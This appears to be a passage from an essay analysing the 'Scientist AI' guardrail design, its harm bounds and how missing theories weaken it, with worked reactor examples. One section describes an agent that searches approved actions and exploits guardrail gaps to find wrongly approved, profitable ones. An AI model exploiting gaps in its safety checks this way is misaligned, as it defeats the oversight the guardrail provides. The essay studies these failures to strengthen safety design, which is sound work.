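0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

or 6.8%. A perfectly consistent Predictor would have answered 6.8% at the start. Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so naming a possibility can change their answer, just as naming the ignition system changed the students' estimates of why cars fail to start. If the Explainer never suggests the enzyme, the answer may stay at 2%.

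The Explainer also affects what the Predictor learns, because the Predictor practices judging unobserved causes on the statements the Explainer suggests. Whenever the training data record that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include among its suggestions the possibility that the claim is true. A system trained on a library from 1868 would therefore have to consider Mendel's claims about peas, which Darwin didn't know about. This rule is a good safeguard against neglecting a published idea, but it can't supply an idea that nobody wrote down.

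The revised system is still a design. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

### Four ways to lose an explanation

A Scientist AI can give a true explanation zero weight because its language cannot express it. Le Verrier had no way to describe curved spacetime, and Kelvin in 1862 had no concept of an atomic nucleus. The missing explanation may also be about people rather than physics. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that the 2025 proposal does not explicitly define what its world model covers, and argues that such models must cover the social world. A model limited to physics could predict that a message will arrive but not that it will start a panic.

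The prior can exclude an explanation that the language can express. A prior of zero excludes it permanently, and a very low one can exclude it in practice. Scientist AI's prior, like Solomonoff's, favours short theories, so a theory that takes 100 more bits to write down starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Evidence can overcome this handicap if the theories predict different things. In the coin example, the hypothesis that the bias is 0.7 could overcome it against the hypothesis that the bias is 0.6 in about 3,200 tosses. But if two theories agree about all the evidence so far, the longer one stays 10³⁰ times less probable. Magnus's example of special relativity in 1785 is similar, since physicists could have stated the idea but had good reason to give it very little weight.

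Some explanations are short and plausible, but the generator never proposes them. The closest historical match is Weismann, who already had the ideas he needed but did not think of the possibility that cells might keep all their hereditary material. Darwin was in much the same position before Galton wrote to him.

Finally, the trained estimator may misjudge an explanation that the generator did propose. Clairaut knew Newton's law of gravity, but his incomplete calculation made it seem to fit the Moon's orbit badly. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimator to similarly underestimate how well a theory fits the data when the theory's predictions take too much computing to work out. They consider this partly useful, since chemists' approximations work better for large molecules than quantum equations that nobody can solve. But the estimator could also rate a false theory above a true one because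 the false theory's predictions are easier to compute.

Stanford's new induction is about ideas that nobody had, so Weismann's case supports it and Clairaut's doesn't. An engineer has to worry about both kinds of failure, because either can make a dangerous action look safe. A longer search might find Weismann's missing idea, but it would not correct Clairaut's calculation or give Kelvin the concept of a nucleus.

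### How Scientist AI differs from scientists

A computer can try ideas much faster than Darwin or Kelvin could. If a generator has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain theory on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of producing it at least once in a million attempts. Speed helps far less when the theory requires many unlikely choices in a row. If the theory takes 50 choices, each of which the generator makes only one time in ten, the chance of producing it on each attempt is one in 10⁵⁰, and no computer could make enough attempts.

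Running more copies of the generator produces more attempts, but the copies all have the same habits of thought because they have the same training. Geologists could disagree with Kelvin's wrong estimate of the Earth's age because they had different evidence and methods. If many companies relied on the same guardrail, they would all have the same gaps.

Scientists also look for evidence that might expose a mistake. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI would average them and have no drive to seek an experiment that could decide between them. They chose this for safety, since a system driven to learn more has a reason to act. People could still use its predictions to design experiments, but they would have to run the experiments and include the results in a later round of training.

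The problem is also worse for AI because an agent might choose actions that exploit the gaps in a guardrail, whereas the gap in Kelvin's list had no effect on how the Sun behaved. An agent could do this without intending to deceive. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one action in 10,000, and those actions happen to be unusually profitable. An agent that searches thousands of approved actions for the most profitable one will tend to find them.

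### What the harm bounds assume

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), lists the worry about agents finding loopholes among its open problems. The researchers looked for a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of harm. They assume that one of several theories that fit the data is right, but that nobody knows which one. Using the highest estimate of harm that any of these theories gives then avoids underestimating the danger.

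Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the paper's most general rule ranks them by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm, provided that

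α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

Suppose there are 1,024 theories with equal priors and the designer wants a 95% guarantee, so δ is 0.05. Then α must be below about 0.00005, and the rule has to account for even very improbable theories. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough to provide a guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The average payoffs depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024, and the machine exploded if a payoff was too high. An agent had up to 25 pulls and learned about the pattern from its winnings. When α was close to zero, the general rule blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to one, explosions were frequent. The true pattern was always on the list, so the experiment measured how much reward caution gave up but did not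 test the danger of a missing theory.

They also point out that when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the closest theories in the class, as Berk had shown, and these may badly underestimate a danger that has not yet appeared in the data. The paper suggests that future bounds might use partial theories, such as cautious accounts of what could go wrong, so that they don't need a single correct theory of everything.

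In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues still require at least one correct model in the class and give every model in it some prior probability. They defend this with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Their language allows programs of any length, so it can express every known scientific model.

This answers the worry about language well, but it doesn't show that training will find the right model. Bengio and colleagues assume separately that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers approach the correct posterior on nearly all the questions it will meet. This assumption could be false if there is a theory that training never reaches. In effect, they have turned the problem of missing theories into a shortage of computing power, which is progress only if the amount needed is feasible.

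Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It measures danger by the harm that the correct posterior would predict, not the harm that would occur. They acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorems also do not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited data or computing.

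A missing explanation also weakens their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 10,000 separate replies to cause a certain harm. If it had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each reply, the chance of misjudging them all would be one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But if the Predictor has never learned that a certain kind of reassurance harms vulnerable people, it may approve that reassurance all 10,000 times, which would make the chance of the harm close to the chance of missing that one explanation.

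### A guardrail with two theories

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), the summary of a talk, claims that people can trust a Scientist AI when it expresses high confidence. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.) A very low estimate of harm expresses high confidence that an action is safe, so it matters how easily a missing theory could change that estimate.

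Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes heating a reactor by ten degrees. The guardrail has two theories of the reaction, with posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a 0.001 probability of a harmful accident and the second 0.01. The average is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0037

If the limit is 0.01, the guardrail allows the action. The cautious rule from 2024 would use the higher figure, 0.01, which equals the limit. But neither method accounts for an impurity that explodes at the higher temperature if no theory on the list includes it.

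The designers could reserve a probability w for unknown theories and assume that these give a probability of harm h. The estimate becomes

(1 − w) × 0.0037 + w × h

With a reserve of 2% and an assumed harm of 0.5, this is about 0.0136, so the guardrail blocks the action. The break-even reserve is about 1.3%. The result depends just as much on h:

| Reserve for unknown theories | Assumed harm 0.01 | Assumed harm 0.1 | Assumed harm 0.5 |
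|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0038, allowed | 0.0047, allowed | 0.0087, allowed |
| 2% | 0.0038, allowed | 0.0056, allowed | 0.0136, blocked |
| 10% | 0.0043, allowed | 0.0133, blocked | 0.0533, blocked |

Nobody knows what theories the reserve stands for, so choosing h, the harm assumed under those theories, is as hard as finding a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis. Using the same h for every action also means the reserve can't help distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. If h is 0.5, a 2% reserve adds 0.01 to every estimate, which equals the limit. The guardrail would then block any action with any known risk, including cooling the reactor. A 1% reserve would allow more actions, but it would have the same effect as lowering the limit for known theories from 0.01 to about 0.005.

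A fixed reserve could even make the 2026 guardrail less cautious. That guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does not. If the known theories give a 0.001 probability of an accident when nobody changes the temperature, heating the reactor multiplies the odds of an accident by 3.7. If the designers add the 2% reserve to both sides, with the same assumed harm of 0.5, heating multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A guardrail that blocks any action that doubles the odds would now allow the heating.

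A better reserve would vary with the action. If the plant has already run 1,000 times at the higher temperature without an accident, the risk of another run is probably below 0.3%, whatever the right theory is. h should be much higher for an action that nobody has tried or that nobody could reverse. An instrumentalist would recommend relying on past reliability in this way, but it helps least with new actions, where people most need a theory.

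Bengio and colleagues prefer to handle uncertainty by widening safety margins and withholding answers. Their 2025 proposal is to estimate how far off the network's probabilities might be and make the guardrail stricter accordingly. This is a sensible way to deal with a poorly trained estimator, but it would not reveal the impurity, because an estimator can be very precise about the theories it has. The 2024 paper also lists excessive caution as an unsolved problem, and a large reserve would add to it.

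### Looking for what is missing

Predictive checks could reveal that the world model lacks something, but they need fresh data and they raise false alarms. If engineers test 1,000 parts of a world model and investigate every result that had a one-in-100 chance of occurring, they should expect about ten false alarms even if the whole model is right. The reactor's theories could also pass every check at the usual temperatures but fail at the new one. Bengio and colleagues compare this overconfidence to the failure of well-established theories when experiments reach untested conditions. They expect such overconfidence to become rarer with training, but that again assumes the Predictor approaches the correct posterior.

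A richer language would let the system express more explanations, but it would also make the search much larger. Every extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, and nearly all of them are useless. Kelvin would have needed the concept of a nucleus to propose fusion, but he could have had that concept without working out that fusion powers the Sun. So a system with a richer language may be able to express an explanation and still never propose it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the generator can learn from patterns in the theories it has already found. This should help most when the missing theory resembles a known one.

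Adding proposers from outside looks more promising, because Scientist AI separates proposing from judging. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator need not be trustworthy as long as the estimator judges its ideas neutrally. Engineers could therefore accept suggestions from chemists, older AI models or a competitor's system without trusting any of them. But the estimator can judge only the arguments it receives, so it cannot assess the impurity explanation if every proposer leaves it out.

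The proposers must therefore have different gaps. If two systems each miss 10% of the serious explanations and their gaps are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the second system instead misses 80% of what the first one misses, both will miss 8%, so the second adds little. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends a related arrangement that combines Scientist AI with independent verification and overlapping guardrails. LawZero plans to train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which should make it somewhat different from the agents it checks, though both would still learn largely from what people have written.

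Tests with known theories withheld could estimate how often the system misses an explanation. In the reactor example, the break-even reserve was 1.3%. To be 95% confident that the system would miss a smaller share than that of the accident causes hidden from it, engineers would need about 230 tests without a failure. Training a large system separately for each test would be extremely expensive. Engineers could hide many causes in one training run, but related documents would still contain hints, much as later knowledge leaked into the models of 1900 and 1930.

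Even a perfect score would not make 1.3% the right reserve for heating the reactor, because unknown causes may be harder to think of than the hidden ones. The results would be more useful for comparing systems. If one generator recovered 90% of the hidden causes and another only 60%, engineers would have good reason to prefer the first. They could also use the causes that both missed to decide where to look for a different kind of proposer.

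Bengio and colleagues suggest other tests for the 2026 design, including some that check whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They also suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. They say that these searches can refute a claim of safety but can't establish one. The searches may also fail to reveal missing explanations, because Predictors that start differently but learn from the same data may all lack the same theory.
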